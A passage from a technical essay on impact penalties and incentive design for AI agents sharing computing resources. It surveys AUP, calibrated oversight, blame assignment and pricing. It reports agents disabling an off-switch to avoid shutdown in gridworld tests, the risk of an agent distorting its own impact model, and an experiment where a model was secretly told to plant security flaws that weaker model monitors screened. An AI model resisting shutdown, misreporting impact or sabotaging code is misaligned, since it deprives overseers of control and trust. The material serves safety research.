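SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing this step. Dividing the penalty by SCALE(s) makes the scaled penalty independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing this step. If an action raises the first to 16 and leaves the second at 10, the penalty is 6 and the scale is 20, so the agent's reward falls by 0.3λ.

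The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues used random goals, reasoning that an action that greatly changes an agent's ability to achieve many goals probably also changes its ability to achieve the right one. Breaking a machine, for instance, interferes with every goal that requires it.

Naiff and Goel show that relative reachability and AUP both add up differences in attainable value between the baseline and the current state. Relative reachability uses one goal per state and counts only losses, while AUP uses a chosen set of goals and counts gains as well. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that avoids being shut down ends up with more ability than it would have in the baseline, and a rule that counted only losses would not penalize this.

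### Whose ability should count?

AUP measures changes in the agent's own ability, but the concern on a shared machine is the effect on other processes. A process that locks memory it can't use leaves less for the others without changing its own ability.

A careless or overcautious process might lock 9 units when it can use at most 4. Only the first 4 make it more capable, so a penalty on its own gain is the same whether it locks 4 units or 9, but a penalty on what other processes lose rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If a process finds a better algorithm and can do its work in 2 units instead of 4, it has become more capable, so a penalty on its own gain goes up even though the other processes are better off.

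Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which introduced AUP, considers measuring impact by what humanity can attain. Turner judged that this would be complicated and that using the agent's own abilities as a proxy led to more desirable behaviour. The proxy makes sense when the world has only one agent, because a state that the agent can no longer reach is also out of reach for a designer who works through the agent. On a cluster, other users act for themselves, and a process can take resources from them without changing its own abilities.

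Some of what others lose is easier to measure on a computer than in the wider world. The operating system tracks how many units are free, and a scheduler tracks which jobs are waiting. Such a penalty also depends on the state of the machine and not on the abilities of a particular process, so an agent doesn't avoid it by acting through another agent. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains this for a similar measure.

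Someone still has to decide which losses matter. Every process changes the machine's temperature, the order of entries in its logs and the timing of everyone's network packets, and nobody would want to penalise those changes. A ten-minute delay may ruin a live demonstration but make no difference to an overnight job. Turner's 2018 article lists "value-agnostic" among AUP's achievements, meaning the measure doesn't depend on information about what humans want. Victoria Krakovna told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. For shared computing, Krakovna's position seems right. Even "fraction of memory lost to others" reflects a decision that memory matters and that every unit matters equally. Choosing what to count is less of a problem for an operator than for someone designing a general-purpose AI system, because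 the operator only needs a short list of resources.

### When waiting looks almost the same as taking

AUP has a weakness that is especially serious for resources anyone can take at any time. It compares acting now with waiting one step, but assumes that after waiting, the agent would pursue each auxiliary goal as well as it could. If the units will still be free a moment later, the agent can take them then, so it loses almost nothing by waiting.

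For example, suppose a single auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step in which the process holds the spare memory. If the process takes the memory now, its attainable utility is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ = 0.996. If it waits one step before taking the memory, the figure is 249. The penalty for taking the memory now is therefore 1, even though the process may keep it indefinitely. If the penalty instead compared taking the memory with never taking it, it would be 250.

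Dividing by the scale of 249 reduces the penalty to about 0.004. In the ten-unit example, a λ of 1 would no longer stop the process from taking 9 units, since it would lose 0.004 and gain 0.2. Even if taking 4 units counted as no impact, λ would have to be about 50 for the process to choose 4 units over 9.

Turner and colleagues found this flaw in their own method, in an example with an off-switch instead of memory. Their main remedy is for the agent to look further ahead, using a model of its environment to simulate two futures. In one it acts and then does nothing for several steps, and in the other it does nothing throughout. The agent then compares its abilities at the end of both. If it would have been shut down during those steps, disabling the switch makes its abilities very different between the two futures and so gets a large penalty.

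This works for the off-switch because the opportunity disappears while the agent waits, but free memory may remain available. If the 9 units are still there after ten steps of waiting, the process can take them then, so its attainable utility is again only slightly lower and the penalty is again close to zero. The longer comparison helps only if another process would have taken the memory in the meantime. Naiff and Goel raise a more general difficulty. The period has to be long enough to include delayed effects, because anything that happens after it ends is not counted.

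In a 2018 article, Turner anticipated that an agent might delay its impact until after the measured period. Turner proposed an additional test called intent verification, which penalises any action that doesn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This should catch actions whose only purpose is to reduce the penalty. It would also catch the program that locks memory it can't use, if it locks one unit at a time, because the fifth unit doesn't help it. But the test has no effect on a process that benefits from each of the 9 units. Turner also acknowledged that the test might be too strict, and that it depends on dividing a plan into small enough actions.

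The same article suggests using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal, so that the agent tries to succeed without becoming more able to succeed. Turner later developed this idea and proposed dividing the penalty by what the agent loses by waiting. In the memory example, that loss is 1, so the penalty would be λ instead of 0.004λ.

The problem with this version is that the agent's best action always gets the same penalty. If the agent loses 1 by waiting, its best action gains 1 over waiting, and the ratio is 1 whether that action starves every other process or uses a machine that nobody wants. A penalty based on the agent's own goal also need not register damage to other people's files if the damage doesn't help the agent. When the agent loses almost nothing by waiting, the divisor is close to zero. Arbital warns against such divisors in general, because an agent could devote all its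 effort to tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

The weakness comes from measuring what the process could do later, so for memory, a simpler fix is to penalize the units that others have lost now. Taking 9 units then incurs a penalty of 0.9λ, even if the process could have taken them a moment later.

### Tests in toy worlds

The early experiments on AUP used small simulated worlds, each with a single agent and no competition for computing resources. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested it in five gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. In four of them it earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and in the fifth for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Each world offered a way to cause a side effect that the reward didn't mention:

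- pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck
- bumping into a person walking back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- putting the rescued vase back on the belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent had 30 random auxiliary goals, a λ of 0.67 and a γ of 0.996. One version learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. The others planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and differed in their baseline or deviation measure.

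| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
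| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures closely match the theory. The starting-state agent stopped the pallet, the inaction agent put the vase back on the belt, and the agent that learned without planning disabled the off-switch because it compared only one step ahead. The comparison slightly understates how well relative reachability can perform. The method passes the vase test when γ is 1, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains.

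They also found an upper limit on λ, like the limit of 2.5 in the memory example. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal and so incurred the full penalty of λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. As few as five random auxiliary goals prevented the side effect in the crate world, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal is closely linked to the ability to achieve others, at least in worlds this small.

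*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a set of much larger games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect its reward.

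Random goals over such a large world would have been too hard to learn, so the team trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps to train this network, then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve the auxiliary goal. For the remaining 3.9 million steps it learned the task itself, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The schedule was somewhat different for the two harder tasks. The team compared the result with PPO, a standard learning method that has no impact penalty.

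AUP's results varied a lot between the four tasks. On the easiest, it had 27.8% of PPO's side effects and a higher reward. On a version of that task with more green cells, it had 63% of PPO's side effects and a lower reward. On a task that involved removing cells, it had about three quarters of PPO's side effects. On the last, where new cells appeared at random, it had 39% of the side effects and 111% of the reward that PPO had.

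The best figure is less certain than it looks. When the team varied the settings on the easiest task, the default version of AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects and earned 98% of PPO's reward. The team also evaluated agents in the same environments they had trained in. The penalty shapes only what an agent eventually learns, so the agent could still do a lot of damage during training.

A simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the starting state, also worked well against side effects on the three tasks where little changed by itself. Agents trained with it caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on two of those tasks, but earned less reward on all three. On the task with randomly appearing cells, they usually earned no reward at all. A busy cluster is more like that task, because jobs arrive all the time. At a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at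 higher values it stopped moving entirely, as it had in the gridworlds when the penalty was too strong.

### Adjusting the penalty while the agent works

In all these experiments, the designer chose λ, or at least the level it would rise to. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to adjust λ automatically. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, applies to an already trained agent and replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer is anything that can score an action, such as a smaller AI model or a simple rule.

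At each step, the agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty D for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for the default, and the system carries out the action with the highest usefulness minus λD. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that something bad happened, and updates λ:

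new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 good outcomes cancel one bad one.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the level at which the agent always chooses the default. The guarantee doesn't depend on what situations come up, even if an adversary chooses them. It does require that the default never causes a loss and that the overseers always score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

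In the ten-unit example, with taking nothing as the default, λ̄ is the upper limit of 2.5. If λ starts at 0, the bound on the average loss is about 14% after 100 decisions and 6% after 1,000. Suppose a loss occurs whenever the process takes 9 units while others are waiting. The process takes 9 units twice, which raises λ to 0.57, and then it switches to 4. Each step without a loss lowers λ slightly until it falls below 0.4, and the process takes 9 units again. After that, it takes 9 units about once every 20 decisions. The operator no longer has to know the right λ in advance, but the method adjusts λ by occasionally letting it fall too low and incurring a loss.

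In the main experiment, an agent running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. One solution used few steps, one a moderate number and one many. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to plant a security flaw in the most thorough solution. The overseers were ten separate calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the proposed change and four randomly chosen files. The default was the solution that used the fewest steps.

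Without oversight, the system solved 29.0% of problems and deployed a flawed solution on 55.0%. With α = 0.05, it solved 14.3% and deployed a flawed solution on 5.0%. Always choosing the default solved 12.0% with no planted flaws. The method therefore hit its target almost exactly, but it solved only about half as many problems as the system without oversight, and only slightly more than the default. The method looked better in a text-based adventure game with ethical choices, where an α of 0.15 reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward, apparently because the ethical choices often also increased reward.

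None of these agents competed for memory or processor time. To use the method on a cluster, the operator would need to observe a loss after each decision, such as a job that had to wait because of the agent. This information often arrives late. Overman and Bayati show that if losses can arrive up to d decisions late, the bound on the average loss after n decisions rises by d/n. With a delay of 100 decisions, the bound is 10 percentage points higher after 1,000 decisions and 1 point higher after 10,000.

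## What changes when every process carries an impact penalty?

The gridworld and SafeLife tests each had only one learning agent, and it carried the impact penalty. On a shared machine, many processes could carry one, and each penalty would then measure effects on the other processes too. The bandwidth game is a simple theoretical setting for studying what this changes.

### The commons game with a penalty

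In the game, n processes share a network line, and a process that demands x earns x(1 − X), where X is total demand. Selfish processes overfill the line. Now subtract λ times the loss that each process causes the others. If the others demand t between them, they earn t(1 − t) when this process demands nothing and t(1 − t − x) when it demands x. The difference is tx, so the process maximises

x(1 − t − x) − λtx.

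Setting the derivative, 1 − t − 2x − λt, to zero gives x = (1 − (1 + λ)t)/2. If all the processes demand the same amount, then t = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = 1/((n + 1) + λ(n − 1)).

With λ = 0, this is the selfish demand of 1/(n + 1). With λ = 1, it is 1/(2n), the joint optimum, because each process now counts the losses it used to ignore at their full value. With λ = 2, each process counts those losses twice and holds back too much. For nine processes, the results are as follows, with earnings shown before the penalty:

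| λ | Demand, each | Total demand | Combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 90% | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 64% | 0.230 |
| 0.9 | 0.058 | 52% | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 35% | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 10% | 0.090 |

Even when the penalty is too strong, the processes here do better than they did when selfish, until λ reaches 10. The penalty also disappears on an idle line, where t is zero, so a lone process still takes half the line whatever λ is.

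However, the processes can reach the right total and still divide the line unfairly. At λ = 1, the best demand is x = 1/2 − t, so each process takes just enough to bring the total to half the line's capacity. Nine equal demands satisfy this rule, but so does any other set of demands that adds up to 1/2. If the processes arrive one after another, the first takes half the line. The others then take nothing, because the first would lose more than a newcomer would gain, and the first has no reason to reduce its demand.

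Above λ = 1, equal shares are an unstable equilibrium. At λ = 2, if one process demands slightly more, each of the others does best to cut back by one and a half times as much. As the processes adjust in turn, one ends up with half the line and the rest with nothing. The 35% in the table therefore holds only while all nine processes demand exactly the same amount. Below λ = 1, adjusting in turn brings the processes back to equal shares, though slowly when λ is close to 1. A λ of 0.9 gives equal shares and 99.8% of the best combined earnings, so a designer who cares about fairness should set λ slightly below 1 or add a separate rule for dividing the line.

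The derivation assumes that the processes are identical, that each has the figure for total demand, and that rewards and losses are in the same units. It also assumes that every process carries the penalty, although Turner and colleagues warned that if a penalty lowers performance, developers may cut corners on safety to gain a competitive advantage.

### What would the others have done?

The loss of tx is calculated with the other processes' demands held fixed. But if one of nine selfish processes had never started, the other eight would each have demanded 0.111 instead of 0.1 and earned 0.0123 instead of 0.0100. The ninth process therefore reduces their total earnings by 0.019. With fixed demands, the estimate is 0.08, more than four times as large.

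A baseline that measures only how full the line is shows even less. The line is 90% full with the ninth process and would have been 89% full without it, although that process holds 10% of the line. All nine processes can make the same calculation and conclude that they hardly matter, much like Arbital's two agents that would each take over if the other stopped. This calculation is especially misleading if an operator uses the size of the penalty directly, for example to cap each process's total impact.

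Calculating the inaction baseline is also circular when every process has a penalty. Process A's behaviour without process B would depend on A's own penalty, which depends on what A expects of B. In the game, an equilibrium settles this because all the processes are identical and know the rules. On a cluster, a process would have to predict how other people's agents would behave in a situation that never occurred. Most of the methods below avoid this by holding the other agents' behaviour fixed.

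### Harm that several processes cause together

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) lists side effects among several agents as an open problem. Feedback on a joint action may show that harm occurred without showing which agent caused it.

Comparing what happened with what would have happened without a given process doesn't always show which processes are responsible. Suppose a machine with 10 units of memory kills every job when demand exceeds 10, and three processes request 4 units each. Removing any one of them would have reduced demand to 8 and prevented the failure, so each appears responsible for all of it. If a fourth process also requests 4 units, removing any one of the four would still have left demand at 12, so none of them appears responsible.

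The same problem appears in the bandwidth game. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines a group's inefficiency as the gap between its best possible joint performance and its actual performance, and an agent's marginal inefficiency as the improvement in joint performance if that agent alone switched to its best policy. For nine selfish processes, the group's inefficiency is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If one process withdrew, combined earnings would rise from 0.09 to 0.16, so its marginal inefficiency is 0.07. The nine marginal figures add up to 0.63, almost four times the group inefficiency they are meant to account for.

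Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, force the individual penalties to add up. In their method, RECON, each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates a penalty R for the harm that the plans cause together, and divides it among the robots, which plan again with their individual penalties. Each robot's part of the penalty is proportional to

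bᵢ = ½(R* + ε + R − Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the lowest joint penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, R* is the largest possible penalty, and ε is a tiny constant. In the four-process example, no process could have reduced the harm alone, so Rᵢ equals R for all of them and each is responsible for a quarter.

This solves the arithmetic, but the division may still be unfair. Suppose one process requests 9 units of memory and another requests 2. Either could have prevented the failure by requesting nothing, so RECON would assign them equal blame. Under max-min fairness, their shares would be 8 and 2, so only the first process requested more than its share. Where an operator has stated an allocation rule, that rule is a better guide to responsibility than who could have prevented the harm.

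Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON on two mobile robots whose routes made some harm unavoidable. When the robots ignored side effects, 40.3% of the states they encountered were harmful. A standard method that compares the joint penalty with what each robot could have changed reduced this only to 38.9%, while a version of RECON that generalises to new situations reduced it to 10.3%. In simulations with 100 agents, basic RECON took between 4 minutes and almost three and a half hours, depending on the task.

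Two of its assumptions make it hard to apply to a cluster. The monitor must already have a measure of how harmful each situation is, and each agent's progress must depend only on its own actions. Processes that compete for a processor slow one another down, which violates the second assumption.

### Small draws that add up

A designer might exempt small impacts so that an agent doesn't have to account for every trivial action. But if the exemption covers any process that takes less than 0.1% of a machine, a thousand such processes can together take nearly all of it without incurring a penalty.

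In the bandwidth game, a thousand selfish processes each demand 1/1,001 of the line, just under the exemption, and together fill 99.9% of it. Each process earns about 0.000001 and lowers the others' combined earnings by about 0.001. With λ = 1 and no exemption, each process would demand half as much in the equal-share outcome, and combined earnings would be 250 times higher.

Penalties that rise with each process's own use have a similar weakness. In the ten-unit memory example, squaring the fraction that a process takes could discourage it from taking 9 units. But a process that takes 0.1% would have a deviation of only one millionth. A thousand such processes would fill the machine with a combined deviation of 0.001, while a single process that filled it would have a deviation of 1.

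The penalty in the bandwidth game avoids this because its rate, λt per unit, depends on total use. On a nearly full line the rate is almost λ, however small a process's own demand is. An operator could do something similar by exempting small requests only while the machine has plenty of room. RECON's simulations used a penalty that grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, since an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor makes little difference. A logarithmic penalty would be a poor choice for a processor or network link, where delays usually grow faster as use approaches capacity.

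Small draws can also accumulate over time. If a stepwise baseline exempts changes below 0.1% at each step, one process can take all of the machine's resources in about a thousand steps.

### Interference

An agent with a starting-state baseline has a reason to block other people's legitimate changes, which is the interference problem mentioned earlier. Several agents with such baselines can also work against one another. Suppose one agent starts when a shared directory is empty and another starts after someone has saved a file there. The first has a reason to delete the file and the second has a reason to restore it, although neither needs the file.

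An inaction baseline prevents this when the changes would have happened anyway, but it can fail when other people respond to what the agent does. Suppose an agent publishes a useful dataset, and ten colleagues start jobs to analyse it. Those jobs would not exist if the agent had never acted, so they count towards its impact, and it could reduce its penalty by blocking them.

A stepwise inaction baseline avoids both kinds of interference. Once the colleagues have submitted their jobs, the jobs will run if the agent does nothing, so leaving them alone adds no penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline and penalises only negative effects. The stepwise baseline still gives a process no reason to return memory. Naiff and Goel's limited-period baseline provides one, but it also brings back some incentive to block responses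 during the period.

### Counting what other agents will earn

A designer can make an agent's reward depend directly on how well other agents do, instead of measuring how far the world has moved from a baseline. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues proposed several versions of this in *Be Considerate* (2021). In the simplest, an agent acts alone until it finishes, and its final reward includes the return that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. The agent doesn't need to know who the others are, but it needs a probability distribution over what future states might be worth to them.

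When agents act at the same time, the reward becomes

r = α₁r₁ + Σᵢ αᵢE[rᵢ],

where r₁ is the agent's own reward, E[rᵢ] is the expected reward of another agent i, and the weights α are "caring coefficients". In the bandwidth game, setting α₁ to 1 and every other α to λ leads to the same demands as the penalty. The rewards differ only by an amount that the process can't affect while the others' demands are fixed.

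Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld based on Minecraft. Two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a factory, and leave. There was only one key, so an agent that left with it prevented the other from finishing. In the test where the agents acted at the same time, only the first agent learned, while the second followed a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
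|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so a weight slightly above 1/90 is enough to make it worthwhile. Above a weight of 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first 8 worse off and the second 8 better off. At exactly 1, the first agent is indifferent between the two orders. As in the bandwidth game, full concern for others gives the best total but doesn't determine who should benefit.

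The shared key resembles a software licence or a lock on a file, so this test is closer to shared computing than one with a breakable vase. But it uses a toy world with one learning agent, and it doesn't show what happens when every agent is considerate. Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted the approach for several agents and found that their two robots entered harmful states 46.8% of the time, more than with no penalty. They attribute this to the joint penalties being smaller when there are few robots, which made each robot less cautious. The result applies to their adaptation, not to the original method.

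Alamdari and colleagues also found a loophole in the version that counts others' returns at the end. If the agent expects to leave others badly off, it can avoid the penalty by never finishing. They proved that the best policy always finishes if every step has a negative reward, future rewards aren't discounted, and finishing is always possible. On a cluster, a process that never exits would keep its memory, so it would need a deadline or a penalty for running time.

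A more recent method lets all the agents learn. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) note that earlier methods often give agents direct access to one another's rewards, which they would rarely have outside a simulation. In their method, each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies that model to other agents' observations and actions to estimate how well they are doing. The agent uses this estimate as part of its own reward or to adjust how strongly it learns from an action. Agents can also use their own value estimates to judge another agent's prospects, since an agent that has just done useful work may not have benefited from it yet.

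The experiments used three games in which selfish learners tend not to cooperate. In Escape Room, some agents must give up some reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. In Clean Up, agents must clean a river so that apples will grow. In Commons Harvest, the closest of the three to shared computing, agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. The best version of the method beat ordinary learners in all three games, both in total return and on a measure that also reflects how evenly the returns are divided. In the first two games, it matched agents that could see the others' true rewards.

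In Commons Harvest, agents with access to true rewards produced more, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. Mohamed and colleagues found more generally that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. They therefore added a record of past returns, which gives less weight to gains by agents that have been ahead. In Escape Room, this spread the job that lowers an agent's own reward among the agents. A similar record could help on a cluster, where the process that arrives first might otherwise keep half the line.

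In the main experiments, every agent earned rewards in the same way, so an agent's own reward model was a reasonable guide to the others' rewards. Processes on a cluster have different goals. A batch job that used its own reward to estimate the harm of delays would assign little harm to a ten-minute delay in someone's live demonstration.

### Whose losses count, and who sets the weights?

An AI agent usually works for one person, and what helps that person can harm someone nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. An agent that reserves graphics processors for its owner could do the same on a cluster.

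They measure the harm as a loss of the bystander's influence over what happens next. The bystander has influence if different actions by the bystander lead to different future states. The loss is the difference between its influence with the trained assistant and its influence with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Relative reachability can miss this loss, because other agents may still be able to bring about a state that the bystander no longer can.

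Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase a user's influence in small gridworlds where boxes could block people's paths. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts were the same. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The user and bystander followed fixed policies, and the assistant's objective gave no weight to the bystander. The results therefore show that the problem can arise, but they don't measure how well a penalty would prevent it.

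Including bystanders means choosing weights for them, and an example from Alamdari and colleagues shows how those weights change an agent's behavior. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 in reward when someone walks through it. If agent 1 gives agent 2 no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 in reward to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path as well. Agent 1 now blocks others to prevent harm it would not have caused. To avoid this on a cluster, a process's penalty should count only the losses the process causes.

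Rewards may also have very different scales. If one program scores a minute's delay as 1 and another scores it as 100, equal weights make the second program's delay count a hundred times as much. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights to correct for this may be difficult, and that someone could choose weights that make an agent deliberately harm others. A follow-up paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), presents concern for others' wellbeing and agency as a way to respect people with different values. An agent with this concern would still need a way to weigh one person's loss against another's.

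Naiff and Goel suggest counting an action as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. They expect people to agree more about what has a large impact than about what is good. This is a cautious rule for rare, serious harms such as deleting files, but for ordinary delays on a busy cluster, it would let the most sensitive user decide how much everyone else could run.

The parties can also settle the terms in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects by contract. The parties list which outside systems count, such as databases and production systems, and agree on what doing nothing means. A change counts only if the agent can't reverse it alone within the agreed time and cost. The definition is theoretical, but it suits shared computing, where an operator already publishes rules of use. The operator of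 a single cluster is the obvious party to set the weights, since it has to balance the needs of all its users. If an agent also uses another company's model service, no single party has authority over both systems.

### Which design problems remain?

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a wider list of unsolved problems with impact penalties. Researchers have since made progress on some of them, mostly for a single agent.

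A safe baseline is hard to find when doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues suggest a default policy designed by experts, but note that this takes time and isn't always possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference point is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Overman and Bayati assume that a safe default already exists, so their calibration method doesn't solve this problem. For a process that hasn't started, staying in the queue is usually a safe default.

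Offsetting is another problem, because an agent should undo some of its effects but not others. Lindner and colleagues propose separating the steps towards a goal from the consequences of achieving it. An agent that saves files from a purge should release the memory it held, because holding it was a step towards the goal, but leave the surviving files alone, because they are a consequence. This distinction is more precise than Naiff and Goel's limited period, but the designer needs a causal model of the task. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

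A penalty can also discourage almost every action in a world where small changes have large, unpredictable effects. Starting any job on a cluster changes the timing of many others, even if nobody is worse off. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of two specific histories. For example, an operator could compare the distribution of waiting times and ignore the exact order jobs finish in. But the estimates would come from a model, and Naiff and Goel warn that an agent that evaluates its own impact has an incentive to distort its model to make that impact look smaller. In 2023, they found little research on this problem.

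The penalty also has to distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it produces. It might choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste, and no value of λ would fix this. Rewards based on other agents' returns can make the distinction, but only if the agent has good estimates of those returns. Mohamed and colleagues' method provides such estimates when agents value similar things.

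To count delayed effects, the designer must also assume something about what the agent will do next. AUP's longer comparison assumes the agent will do nothing, so a robot that plans to jump can't include its landing in the comparison. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's current policy instead. Yang and colleagues do this when they measure a bystander's loss over the trained assistant's whole course of action, but they use the result to evaluate the assistant, not to penalise it.

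The last choice is λ. A designer might start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction could take the agent straight from inaction to harm. Overman and Bayati have since addressed this by adjusting λ as losses occur. Their software experiment also weakens the claim in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. But the calibration controls one agent's average loss. If several agents calibrate separately and each sees every delay on a shared machine, one disruptive process could raise λ for all of them, so the operator would still have to determine which process caused each delay.

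## Can prices, quotas and congestion signals make moderation pay?

The operator of a shared machine can't build an impact penalty into other people's programs, but can often change the programs' quotas, the prices charged for resources, or the information the programs receive about the load.

### A charge that corrects the commons game

In the commons game, each of n processes demands x of a network line and earns x(1 − X), where X is total demand. Suppose the operator charges p for each unit of bandwidth. If the others demand t between them, a selfish process now maximises

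x(1 − t − x) − px.

Setting the derivative, 1 − t − 2x − p, to zero and putting t = (n − 1)x gives x = (1 − p)/(n + 1). The joint optimum is 1/(2n) each, so the operator needs 1 − p = (n + 1)/(2n), or

p = (n − 1)/(2n).

This charge is 0 for a lone process, 0.444 for nine processes and 0.495 for 99. It equals the harm that one more unit does to the other processes at the optimum. Together, those processes then hold (n − 1)/(2n) of the line, and the value of each unit they hold falls by as much as total demand rises.

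The charge also determines how the processes divide the line, which an impact penalty with a weight of 1 did not. Under a fixed charge, each process's best demand satisfies x = 1 − p − X. The right-hand side is the same for every process, so the only equilibrium is for all of them to demand the same amount.

The charge can still leave the processes worse off. With nine of them, each earns 0.028 and pays 0.025, which leaves 0.003, compared with 0.010 when they were all selfish and paid nothing. They gain only if the operator returns the money, for example as equal credits that don't depend on how much each process used.

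The operator also has to know how many processes are active. If eight of the nine leave and the charge stays at 0.444, the remaining process demands only 0.278 of the line instead of half. A fixed quota does worse here. A quota of 1/18 each produces the joint optimum while all nine are running, because a selfish process would use its whole quota, but a process left alone with that quota earns about a fifth of what it could. However, a quota caps total use even when the operator has misjudged what bandwidth is worth to the processes.

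### Auctions for processor time and rents for storage

An auction can find a price without anyone calculating it. In *Incentive Engineering*, Miller and Drexler proposed auctioning processor time one slice at a time. The highest bidder runs and pays the second-highest bid.

They chose this rule because it gives a selfish process a reason to bid what a slice is worth to it. If winners paid their own bids, a process would try to guess the next-highest bid and offer slightly more. When winners pay the runner-up's bid, a process's own bid determines only whether it wins. If a slice is worth 7 credits to a process, it therefore does best to bid 7. When the best rival bid is 5, the process pays 5 whether it bids 6 or 60, but if it bids 4, it loses a slice it could have had for 5. When the best rival bid is 9, a bid of 10 wins, but the process pays 9 for a slice worth 7.

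A process needs processor time to bid for processor time, so one whose bid is too low never runs and never gets a chance to raise it. Miller and Drexler's solution was to let a process's bid rise automatically while it waits, at a rate the process chooses when it joins. If slices are selling for 9 credits, a process whose bid starts at 0 and rises by 2 credits per millisecond will run after 5 milliseconds. Urgent processes can start with a higher bid, up to a limit, or choose a faster rate. If every bid starts at 0 and rises at the fastest rate, the processes take turns, as under an ordinary scheduler. A waiting process is sure to run eventually only if the price of a slice stays bounded. Miller and Drexler expected prices to stay bounded in an open system, where owners would add processors when prices were high.

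Malicious bidding is harder to rule out. One design constraint was that no process should be able to make a competitor pay a high price while avoiding that price itself. In a second-price auction, the loser's bid sets what the winner pays, so a process could bid just below a rival to drain its account. The main deterrent is that the process might misjudge the rival's bid, win, and have to pay.

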